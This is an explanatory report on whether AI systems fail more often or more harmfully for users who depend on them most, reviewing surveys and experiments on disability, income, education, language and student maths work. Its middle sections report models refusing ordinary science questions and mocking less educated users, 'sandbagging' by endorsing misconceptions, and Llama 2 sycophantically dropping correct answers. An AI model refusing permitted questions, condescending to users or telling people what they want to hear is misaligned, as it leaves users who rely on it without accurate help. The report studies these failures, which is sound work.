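# Do AI systems fail most often for the users who depend on them most?

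## What does it mean to depend on an AI system, and to be failed by it?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models with a conversational interface, and many also accept speech and photographs. Researchers usually measure how good a model is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and publishing the share it gets right. That share is an average over the whole set, so it may not match the model's accuracy on the questions a particular person asks.

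Someone who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer, left school early, speaks little English or cannot see the label on a medicine may gain more from an AI system than a professional who already has other help. But the writing, speech and photographs of these users often differ from the material developers use to train and test AI systems. Researchers in education, medicine, law and accessibility have studied, mostly separately, whether AI is less accurate for these users, and their results do not all agree.

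### Dependence and its parts

Dependence is how much a person relies on a system. It is greater when the person has no alternative, when an error would do more harm, and when the answer is harder to check. These conditions often occur together, but not always.

Suppose an uninsured man with a cough asks a chatbot how long to wait between doses of a syrup. He has no doctor to ask, but he can check the answer in seconds against the label on his bottle. A fourteen-year-old who asks why ice floats is in nearly the opposite position. She can ask a teacher in the morning, and a wrong explanation will lose her a mark or two, but she has little chance of spotting the mistake because she doesn't understand the topic yet.

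*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a 2026 study by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, includes a real conversation in which someone pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Misunderstanding a lawyer's email can be expensive, but this person can call the lawyer and ask what it means.

The accessibility case comes from *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a survey report from the American Foundation for the Blind. One respondent asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of topical medicine and got the instruction to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." An error could be dangerous and the respondent couldn't read the label, though they did have people to ask and resolved to confirm with a human from then on. They caught the mistake because a cream isn't chewed.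 Had the tool said to apply the cream four times a day when the label said once, the answer would have given them no reason to doubt it. How hard an answer is to check depends partly on the user and partly on the error, and plausible errors are harder to notice. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a standing problem with the visual tools that blind people use, because the errors may be difficult to verify without sight.

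### Four kinds of failure

A failure can be a wrong answer, a needless refusal, a misread input, or advice given without asking for a fact it needs. Another of Hanuschock and Silverman's respondents used AI to get through tax forms that did not work with a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud), and would have filed serious mistakes without a human check. In the same survey, a respondent with a physical disability wanted the tool to describe photographs without refusing because of adult content. An example of misread input is the automatic captions that gave one respondent the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

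A missing fact is easier to overlook because the answer may be correct for somebody else. A tenant who writes only that the landlord is keeping the deposit, and asks what to do, has made an underspecified request, because the right advice depends on where the tenant lives and what the tenancy agreement says. A lawyer would ask about both. Benchmark questions usually supply all the facts, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a chatbot would ask too.

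### Three questions in one

The question of whether AI fails most often for the people who depend on it most combines three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

One question is whether dependent users get errors more often than other users. The error gap is the difference in error rate between two groups of users of the same system, and researchers can measure it wherever they know the right answers.

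Another question is whether the gap follows need itself or some other trait. One of the foundation's respondents uses captions on video calls with a grandmother who is nearly deaf. The software transcribes the grandmother's own speech poorly, and the respondent wonders whether the cause is her ageing voice or her strong southern accent. The errors come from her voice, not from the deafness that makes her need captions, so a woman with perfect hearing and the same voice would presumably get the same errors. The cause makes no difference to the grandmother, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, since recordings of more southern speakers might help and recordings of more deaf people might not.

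The remaining question is whether the resulting harm is greater. It can be, even with no error gap at all.

### Counting the harm

A simple formula shows why:

**expected harm per answer = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost of an uncaught error**

The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the user notices before acting on them. Suppose group A gets a wrong answer 10% of the time and catches 80% of the errors, while group B gets one 12% of the time and catches 40%. (These numbers are invented, though researchers have measured catch rates in some settings.) The error rates differ by only two percentage points, but group A misses errors in 2% of answers (0.10 × 0.20), while group B misses them in 7.2% (0.12 × 0.60), or 3.6 times as many.

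Most of this difference comes from checking. The error rates differ by a factor of 1.2, while the share of errors that users miss differs by a factor of 3. To bring group B's rate of uncaught errors down to 2% by improving accuracy alone, developers would have to cut its error rate from 12% to about 3.3%, a third of group A's. If an uncaught error also does three times as much harm in group B, for example because there is no doctor to correct it, the group's expected harm per answer is nearly eleven times group A's.

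The formula treats a caught error as harmless, but checking takes time and sometimes another person's help. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study based on focus groups with 20 disabled people, counts this labour among the extra burdens on disabled users. The formula also assigns zero harm to refusals, because users always notice them and the catch rate is therefore 100%. This is plainly wrong for someone who has no other source of help. Finally, the formula multiplies averages, although the errors that users miss may be more harmful than average.

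Finally, the formula gives harm per answer, while survey evidence on harm also depends on how many questions people ask. Among 622 users of AI image descriptions, Hanuschock and Silverman found that 21% of blind and low-vision users had suffered from an error, against 9% of sighted users. They suggest this is because blind users cannot confirm a description by eye and may use descriptions for riskier things, such as medical and financial papers. Both reasons are plausible, and the formula includes both. But 51% of the blind and low-vision users had AI describe something at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. Blind users therefore had far more chances to encounter an error, so their harm per description could be the same as for sighted users, or even lower. However, people can only report the errors they discovered, and blind users may have discovered fewer.

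AI captions show a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users, 13 (24%) reported a harmful mistake, compared with 4% of nondisabled users. Deaf and hard-of-hearing users also used captions more often, with 54% reading them daily, compared with 20% of hearing users.

### Who actually relies on AI?

Using an AI system often is different from depending on it. A programmer may ask a chatbot fifty questions a day and test every answer by running the code, while an uninsured patient may ask one question a year and act on the answer. The people with the fewest alternatives are not the heaviest users of AI in general, though they are for some particular uses.

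*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Use rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults, according to Gizmodo's report on the survey. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Most non-users seem content not to use one. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how as a major reason.

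The pattern in Australia was much the same in 2024, when overall use was lower. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *The AI Divide in Australia* (2025) draws on a survey that reaches more people with poor digital access than most surveys do. It found that 62% of people with a bachelor's degree had recently used generative AI, compared with 37% of those who had finished high school. The figure was 34% for people with a disability and 46% for all Australians. But people who spoke another language at home were more likely to have used these tools than those who spoke only English (59% compared with 41%). The American Foundation for the Blind's *Select Uses and Benefits of AI* found a similar difference in the US, where 48% of non-native speakers who used AI for notes and writing did so at least weekly, compared with 29% of native speakers.

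Whether disadvantaged people use AI more for health information depends on the kind of disadvantage. In a Pew survey, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) found that 32% of uninsured adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 21% of insured adults. A difference remained after they accounted for age, income and other factors. But use was higher among people with postgraduate degrees (29%) than among those with a high school education or less (19%). In a March poll, KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), but no more likely to have asked about their physical health. That poll was about a quarter the size of Pew's and may have been too small to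 detect a modest difference. In a larger poll in May, KFF (2026) found that about three in ten adults used AI for health information at least monthly, with little variation by income or education.

Poorer people do not use AI for health much more than richer people do, but their reasons differ a great deal. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025. In households with incomes under $24,000, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% at $180,000 and above. This is much better evidence of dependence than any figure for frequency, although most of the poorest users did not give that reason. Among recent users at all incomes, 59% were reading up before seeing a doctor, and 14% had skipped a visit because of the AI's answers.

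Two surveys also offer hints about people's ability to check information. In the Pew survey, 56% of lower-income adults found it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate, compared with 44% of upper-income adults. In KFF's May poll, graduates and high earners were more confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health advice. Confidence is a poor measure of how often people catch errors, though, because a person can be confident and wrong.

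The income gap is clearest in schoolwork. According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, published in February 2026, one in five US teenagers in households earning under $30,000 do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share is similar in households earning up to $75,000 and falls to 7% above that. The income figures don't show whether these teenagers depend on chatbots. A teenager may use one because nobody at home can help with algebra, or because it is quicker than doing the work alone.

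The most excluded people seem to be largely absent among those who use chatbots for legal problems. Of the 1,428 people in the JUSTICE survey with a recent legal dispute, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it, and these were younger, more often male and more often employed than the rest. Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. They drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), which may be because some used the chatbot instead of a lawyer, or because people with smaller disputes are more likely to skip the solicitor and try a chatbot. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so they could not reach people who are offline. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* presents AI as a route to help for people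 who would otherwise have none. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) accepts that AI meets some unmet need, but concludes that it is not helping the most excluded.

**Disability.** Need and heavy use coincide most clearly in tools that replace a sense, as the daily figures for image descriptions and captions show. They do not coincide for AI in general. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the foundation's survey, found that 58% of disabled respondents used AI for notes and writing, compared with 64% of nondisabled respondents. The survey covered only people who already used AI, and about 72% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so it included few disabled people with little schooling, who may have the fewest alternatives.

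People can also depend on an AI system without trusting it. Amy, a deaf participant in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups, used AI to transcribe her Zoom classes because her school had not provided transcription. She thought she might have had to retake the course without the transcripts, but she told the researchers that she did not trust any generative AI tool.

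## Do chatbots give worse answers when the user seems less educated or less fluent?

People with different schooling ask different questions, so comparing the answers real users get reveals little about how a chatbot treats them. Researchers therefore keep the question fixed and change only the identity cue, which is anything in a conversation that suggests who the user is. The cue may be stated, such as a description of the user's background, or implied by a dialect or voice. If the right answer is the same for everyone, a difference in accuracy larger than the model's random variation must come from the cue.

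### The biography experiment

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from early 2024. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each model also answered the questions without a biography as a control.

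Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 with user biographies, most of them written by GPT-4. The less educated users in an appendix to the 2024 version of the paper are Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars, and Alexei, who fishes near his Russian village and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" Their educated counterparts are a Harvard neuroscientist and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On SciQ, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude. Llama 3's drop was weak and limited to the less educated user who was also a non-native speaker, and GPT-4's was not statistically significant.

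Another part of the experiment compared users from different countries. For the educated users, the researchers took real biographies of doctoral students from university websites and changed the names and institutions. They couldn't find real biographies for the less educated users, so they had GPT-4 write them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over a male and a female version of each user.

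| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education | China, high education | China, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.9 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
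| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 89.7 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 75.8 | 90.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 95.1 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 95.5 | 83.8 |

On SciQ, Claude lost less than 4 points for less educated Americans but nearly 16 for less educated Iranians. GPT-4 lost only 2 or 3 points on SciQ for less educated users, but it made so few errors to begin with that this was an increase of about 60%. Its TruthfulQA scores hardly changed. Llama 3 lost 13 to 15 points on SciQ, but on TruthfulQA it was no worse for less educated users, and for one of the Iranian biographies it was significantly better.

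The comparison in the table doesn't cleanly isolate education, because real people wrote the educated biographies and GPT-4 wrote the others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also made matched pairs of biographies that differed only in education. With these, GPT-4 showed no significant drop on either test, but Claude did. On SciQ, Claude lost 0.8 points for an educated Iranian, 3.9 for a less educated American and 26.3 for a less educated Iranian, far more than the first two losses combined.

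Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. It scored about 90% on SciQ with the real biographies of educated Americans. In the matched pairs of invented biographies, it scored 67.4% for the educated American and 74.3% for the less educated one, so low education can't explain the drop. The scores for educated Americans differ by 22 points, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and invented biographies. Something else in the invented biographies, perhaps the detail about hobbies, seems to have lowered the model's scores.

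### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the user's biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It refused less educated Americans 3.01% of the time and educated foreigners 3.77%, so only the combination of less education and being foreign raised the rate substantially. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners 0.03% and 1.83% of the time, both slightly below their rates with no biography. The researchers measured accuracy as a share of all questions, including refused ones, so refusals account for part of Claude's lower scores.

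Some of the refused questions were ordinary school science. When one user asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music, and suggested a different subject. It answered the same question correctly for other users. The topics it refused to discuss with less educated users from Iran or Russia included nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks.

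The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, against less than 1% for educated users. Claude sometimes imitated the user's English, even when it answered correctly. It told Alexei that a diagram was a bar graph and added "Easy way to compare numbers, da?" In other replies it seemed to confuse itself with the user. One apologised that "this ol' boy's expertise" was in car repair and whittling, which are Jimmy's hobbies. A biography followed directly by a question looks a lot like an instruction to play a character, and Claude may sometimes have taken it for one. The mockery would then be partly a misreading of the prompt, but it would hardly be less insulting to a real user.

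### Sandbagging

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took the idea and one of the biographies from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). That paper used "sandbagging" to mean a model's tendency to endorse misconceptions when the user appears less educated, though the word now often means a model hiding its abilities during a test. The 2022 experiment compared "very educated" with "very uneducated" users only on TruthfulQA, using models that were not public. It also reported no score without a biography, so it could not show whether describing the user as uneducated made the answers worse or describing the user as educated made them better.

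The proposed cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to repeat popular misconceptions to users who sound like those raters.

If this theory is right, the gap should be widest on questions that tempt people into a false belief. TruthfulQA labels 437 of its questions as adversarial, meaning they target a weakness in truthfulness, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on those questions but not on the rest. Claude, which had the largest gaps, did about equally badly on both kinds. The theory also doesn't explain why Claude would refuse to say when ovulation occurs, since a refusal wouldn't flatter a rater. Poole-Dayan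 and colleagues suggest that Claude refuses because training taught it to hold back when it might mislead someone. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either. Testing them would require training models on ratings from different groups of people.

### Have newer models improved?

The experiment has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Language models tend to produce caricatures when asked to describe a type of person, and Jimmy and Alexei are caricatures. Few people describe their background before asking a science question. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

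*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest retest. It put a one-sentence description of the user before factual questions from five benchmarks, and one set of descriptions varied the user's reading level. On PubMedQA, which contains biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8% for advanced readers and 31.0% for the most basic ones. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.2% and 51.1%. It still had a gap of about 5 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but almost none on trivia. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had no consistent gap. These results need some caution because a basic reader in this study could be "a young student" rather than an adult who left school early.

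Other results from the same study suggest that low status may not have been the main problem. When Akpinar and colleagues described users with randomly chosen backgrounds unrelated to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's score on PubMedQA fell from 40.2% to 18.1%. One of the six models refused to tell an orthodontist, a highly educated user, which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, giving the reason that its knowledge was "focused on dentistry". The model had apparently adopted the user's identity, as Claude 3 Opus seems to have done with Jimmy's, though this happened in only 35 of the 2,000 changed answers the researchers examined. Much more often, the response included a claim not to know (868 cases) or a remark that the question didn't match the person (565).

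A fisherman asking about ovulation is the same kind of mismatch. Some of the apparent prejudice against less educated users in the biography experiment may therefore have been confusion about irrelevant details. Confusion can't explain all of it, because the matched biographies had the same hobbies and Claude still did worse for the less educated user. But a mismatch effect would also harm less educated people, since benchmark questions about science will seem out of place more often when a mechanic asks them than when a professor does.

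Irrelevant backgrounds caused smaller losses in the two models from 2025. On PubMedQA, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 49.4% to 45.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 45.1% to 41.8%. Both drops were statistically significant and occurred even though the researchers had told the models to be objective. On the other four benchmarks, the two models lost little or nothing. The researchers didn't test reading level on either model, so the direct evidence on education covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

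The audit *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) made 30 requests for career advice on behalf of each of eight identity groups and found no refusals, though tone and hedging varied between groups. This suggests that the problem of refusing harmless questions may be solved in the models tested, but career advice is a much easier test than questions about bombs and anatomy, and the audit measured style rather than accuracy.

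### When a chatbot remembers the user

Putting a biography before every question is less artificial than it was in 2024, because ChatGPT's memory feature now stores personal details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. If a user mentions leaving school at fifteen while asking for help with a job application, that detail might still affect the answer to a medical question months later. Poole-Dayan told MIT News that chatbots could worsen existing inequities.

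So far the evidence on memory is more about how well models understand people than about factual accuracy. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same emotional scenarios with different stored user profiles. Several of the stronger models were more accurate about what people in the scenario were feeling when the user profile was socially advantaged. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant stored preferences interfere with a model's understanding of what the user is asking for. This interference fits the orthodontist's case, and it would affect users of every background.

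### Cues that users do not state

Most people don't tell a chatbot how educated they are, but it may infer this anyway. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* describes an experiment that changed this inference directly. Earlier research had found the pattern of activity inside Llama 2 that tracks the user's apparent education, and the experimenter strengthened or weakened this pattern without changing the conversation. The user then insisted on a wrong answer to a school maths problem that the model had answered correctly. Llama 2 accepted the wrong answer 62% of the time normally, 97% when it represented the user as educated and 39% when it represented them as uneducated.

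Here the supposedly uneducated user was better off, because the model kept its correct answer. The advantage reversed when the model was wrong and the user was right. Llama 2 accepted corrections from educated users 99.5% of the time and from uneducated users 64% of the time. This second case applies to people who know their own tenancy or symptoms better than the chatbot does. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the experiment covers only one kind of task.

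*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models judged speakers of African American English negatively even when the same models described Black people positively. But a model's judgement of a speaker need not affect the answers that speaker gets. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) studied the answers by asking two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete sentences on race, religion, gender and politics. In some versions the user said they were Black, Singaporean or White, and in others the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore.

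Stating a Black identity raised refusals and moved the answers further from the Wikipedia text the researchers used as a reference. With dialect, refusals were near zero and answers were slightly closer to the reference than with standard English. This conflicts with the expectation of Poole-Dayan and colleagues that their results would carry over to traits users reveal less explicitly. Dialect users did get more negative content on sensitive subjects, especially politics and religion. But the dialect consisted of one short scripted instruction per variety (one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and similarity to Wikipedia is a rough measure of accuracy. The result shows that stated and unstated cues can have opposite effects, but it doesn't settle how a chatbot treats someone who writes in dialect throughout.

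Users who speak to a chatbot can't easily hide their voice, even if they leave out biographical details. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui et al., 2026) tested eight models that process speech directly, using matched recordings of men and women saying the same words. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked which of two occupations fitted the speaker, and its odds of choosing the stereotypically male one were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. The ratio was about 1.3 when the same words were given as text with a gendered name. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, and these were generally poor at telling men's voices from women's.

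Voice matters here because it lets people who struggle to read or type use chatbots. But the experiment measured gender stereotypes, and it provides no evidence that women got less accurate answers. It also leaves open whether a voice that suggests little schooling lowers accuracy, and whether the software recognizes the words correctly.

### When the question itself is in imperfect English

Alexei's biography was in broken English, but the questions that followed it were in standard English. Real non-native speakers also write their own questions, and a model may fail because it misunderstands the wording, regardless of what it infers about their background.

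Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite benchmark questions as a beginner in English might phrase them, with errors typical of speakers of eight languages. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% (Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (French speakers), roughly doubling its error rate. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by a similar amount. Adding typos lowered the scores further.

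There is reason to doubt that these figures apply to real users. If they do, they show a larger gap than most of the biography results, and in a recent model. All four models lost about 19 to 22 points on school maths problems, although two of them were small and much weaker than GPT-5.2. A stronger model should be better at working out what a clumsy sentence means, so the similar losses may mean that the rewriting removed information needed to answer some questions. Testing people on the rewritten questions would help to settle this. The researchers also chose beginner-level English to make the effect as visible as possible, and most people who use a chatbot in a second language write better than that.

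In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a much smaller effect with more realistic material. They took writing requests that Chinese speakers had actually sent to chatbots and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They scored the replies of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fluency had several dimensions, such as vocabulary and organisation, each on a four-point scale. Moving up one point on a dimension raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

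The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but a poorly organised request with a limited vocabulary tended to get a reply with the same weaknesses. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter because their own English is poor may therefore get a correct letter that is less persuasive than the one a fluent speaker would get. The effect was modest and could be partly an artefact, because human readers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some of the less fluent requests may have asked for something slightly different.

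### Asking in Spanish

A user who isn't comfortable in English can also write in another language. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, asked six current models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Analysts compared the answers with official rules and judged 71% of the English ones accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*).

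Every model was less accurate in Spanish than in English, but the size of the gap varied widely. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64% to 40%. GPT-5.5 was more accurate in Spanish than four of the other five models were in English, so a Spanish speaker's choice of chatbot could matter more than their choice of language.

About 64% of the decline came from answers that were correct at their core but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. Outdated or false answers rose from 12% to 18%. When someone asked in Spanish whether they could vote by mail, only 42% of answers were complete, 35 points fewer than in English. Such omissions are hard to catch, especially for a voter who can't read the English version of the state's website.

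The models rejected 91% of false claims about elections in English and 89% in Spanish, so they don't seem to have trouble with Spanish itself. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), a test of three older models in 12 languages, found that none of them did best in English and that GPT-4o came close to human accuracy in Spanish. Scores were consistently low in Greek and Japanese.

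According to ISD, de la Fuente attributes part of the election gap to a shortage of sources in Spanish. That would explain why the models had little trouble with widely debunked claims but struggled with local procedures. The gap may also arise because the models sometimes answered without looking anything up. Of the Spanish answers to ordinary questions that cited no source, fewer than one in ten were complete. The overall figures probably make the models look worse in both languages than they are nationally, because ISD chose states with complicated or recently changed rules. ISD also asked each question only once, but neither choice would obviously produce a gap between the languages.

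### Translation in an emergency

When people text 911 in one Ohio city, AI translation affects whether the dispatcher understands them at all. The city's system is advertised as supporting 55 languages. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe a visit to the call centre in September 2025 with two colleagues who work with immigrant and refugee victims of crime. The colleagues tried the system in Arabic and Nepali.

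Both had problems with the system. It was built for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most of the area's Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters, and the colleague testing the system wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Two testers can't establish an error rate, and the call centre had none because its supplier had provided no evaluation data. But the system failed on the way these communities normally write, so the failures are unlikely to be rare.

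How often mistranslations go unnoticed may be a bigger problem than how often they occur. The dispatcher sees the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting isn't told that a machine is translating, and sees neither the translation nor the language the system detected. Both could miss a mistranslation that happens to make sense. The city provides human interpreters for voice calls, and dispatchers encourage people to call if they safely can. The people who depend most on translated texts are therefore those who can't speak or hear on the phone, or who are hiding from someone who might overhear.

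## Do AI tools read and teach struggling students less well?

Students often photograph a page of maths for a chatbot because something on the page is wrong. Such a page is an atypical input, unlike most of the material developers use to train and test a system, where the maths is mostly correct. Researchers have tested how well models read students' mistakes and, in separate trials, how much students learn with an AI tutor.

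### Reading handwritten maths

*DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from real handwritten answers to 188 school maths problems, from Grade 2 (ages seven and eight) to high school. US students had submitted the answers through an online learning platform. Experienced teachers described each page and wrote 11,661 questions about what the students had drawn, how they had approached the problem and what they had got wrong. Language models turned the teachers' descriptions into another 44,362 questions. The researchers removed images that were too blurry or might identify a student, leaving 2,030, so the benchmark excludes the worst photographs, which a real tutor would have to deal with. The models tested, including GPT-4o, could identify the type of paper but struggled to tell whether an answer was right.

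*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the benchmark's creators, compared the accuracy of 11 models from 2025 on pages with and without a mathematical mistake. A majority vote of three language models decided whether each answer was close enough to the reference answer. Most questions (79%) asked for a description of the page, such as how many triangles the student drew.

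The models were less accurate on pages with mistakes, mainly because of these description questions. This is a little surprising, because a triangle should be equally easy to count whether or not it belongs in the answer. But some problems may be hard both for students to solve and for models to read, which would produce a gap even if mistakes themselves made no difference. Lucy and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same problem, using this regression:

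**accuracy on a page = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the work is correct, 0 if it is not) + problem effect + residual**

Accuracy here is the model's average score on the description questions about one page. The problem effect is a separate number for each problem that accounts for how hard that problem's pages are to describe, whichever student wrote them. β₁ is therefore the difference in accuracy between correct and faulty answers to the same problem. It ranged from 0.059 for GPT-5 to 0.101 for Llama 4 Scout, so the models described correct work about 6 to 10 percentage points more accurately than faulty work.

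Students who make mistakes might also have messier handwriting or take worse photographs, which could explain the gap. To test this, Lucy used a digital pen to redraw 336 answers, paired as correct and faulty answers to the same problem, keeping everything where the student had put it. If messiness caused the gap, the gap should have disappeared in the redrawn answers. The table shows the gaps for the four models tested, in percentage points. The last column comes from a further analysis of the models' mistakes.

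| Model | Gap on the same problem, all pages | Gap on the 336 original pages | Gap after redrawing | Wrong descriptions of faulty work that fitted correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

Redrawing generally raised the models' scores, but all four still did significantly worse on faulty work. Claude's gap shrank by about two-fifths, so messiness might explain part of it, but Gemini's grew slightly. With only 336 pages, changes of this size could be due to chance. Because the models generally scored higher on clean drawings, students who work on paper may get worse readings than students who draw on a screen, and not every classroom can afford screens.

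### "Seeing" the right answer

Many of the wrong descriptions were plausible. In one problem, students drew squares to represent cups of red paint. A student who got the problem wrong drew 12 squares, but a model reported 9, the number drawn by a student who got it right. A tutor relying on that description would have no reason to correct the drawing and might praise it.

Lucy and colleagues checked how often this happened, using description questions that teachers had asked about several students' answers to the same problem. When a model gave a wrong answer about faulty work, its answer would have been true of most of the correct pages in 29% to 35% of cases. Questions that took something for granted seemed especially likely to mislead the models. One asked how many dots the student had included in their array, although this student had not drawn an array.

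These percentages suggest that models partly fill in the page with what they expect, but some of the matches must be coincidences. If a question has only two possible answers and the faulty page differs from the correct ones, any wrong answer about it will match the correct pages. The analysis includes no estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. About two-thirds of the wrong descriptions did not match, so they need another explanation.

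If models do fill in the page by guessing from the problem, they will usually be right about students who solved it, even if they have barely read the students' work. Some of the gap may therefore come from lucky guesses about correct pages. The models may be reading correct and incorrect pages equally badly, though the result is the same for the student who drew 12 squares.

### Judging whether the work is correct

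Questions about correctness were the hardest kind in the benchmark. About half of them were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had put the decimal point in the right place. Guessing would score 50% on those, and some models did barely better.

Difficulty reading the page is only part of the problem. Lucy and colleagues gave the models a teacher's written description of each page, leaving out 262 pages where the description touched on correctness. The models' judgements improved but remained less accurate than the same models' answers to other kinds of question without a description. Having a model write its own description first helped nearly as much as using the teacher's.

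The results are mixed on whether this weakness harms struggling students most. Some models missed real mistakes, while others reported mistakes that weren't there, which harms students who answered correctly. Models from the same developer also differed. The open-ended question "What errors does the student make in their response?" is also harder to answer for faulty work, where the model has to identify the errors, than for correct work, where it only has to say there are none.

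### From faulty pages to struggling students

Lucy and colleagues sorted pages by whether they contained a mistake, without looking at the students' records. A page where a strong student slipped once is therefore grouped with pages from a student who is lost. Struggling students make more mistakes, so models will misread their work more often, but the accuracy gap between students should be smaller than the gap between pages with and without mistakes. Suppose one student makes mistakes on 20% of pages and another on 60%, and a model is 9 points less accurate on those pages for both of them. Its average accuracy will be only 3.6 points lower for the second student (0.4 × 9).

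That average understates the problem, because the extra errors fall on the pages where a student needs help. We also can't learn much about rich and poor students from this comparison. The researchers estimate that 85% of the images came from schools that receive federal money for low-income students, so most of the correct work came from those schools too.

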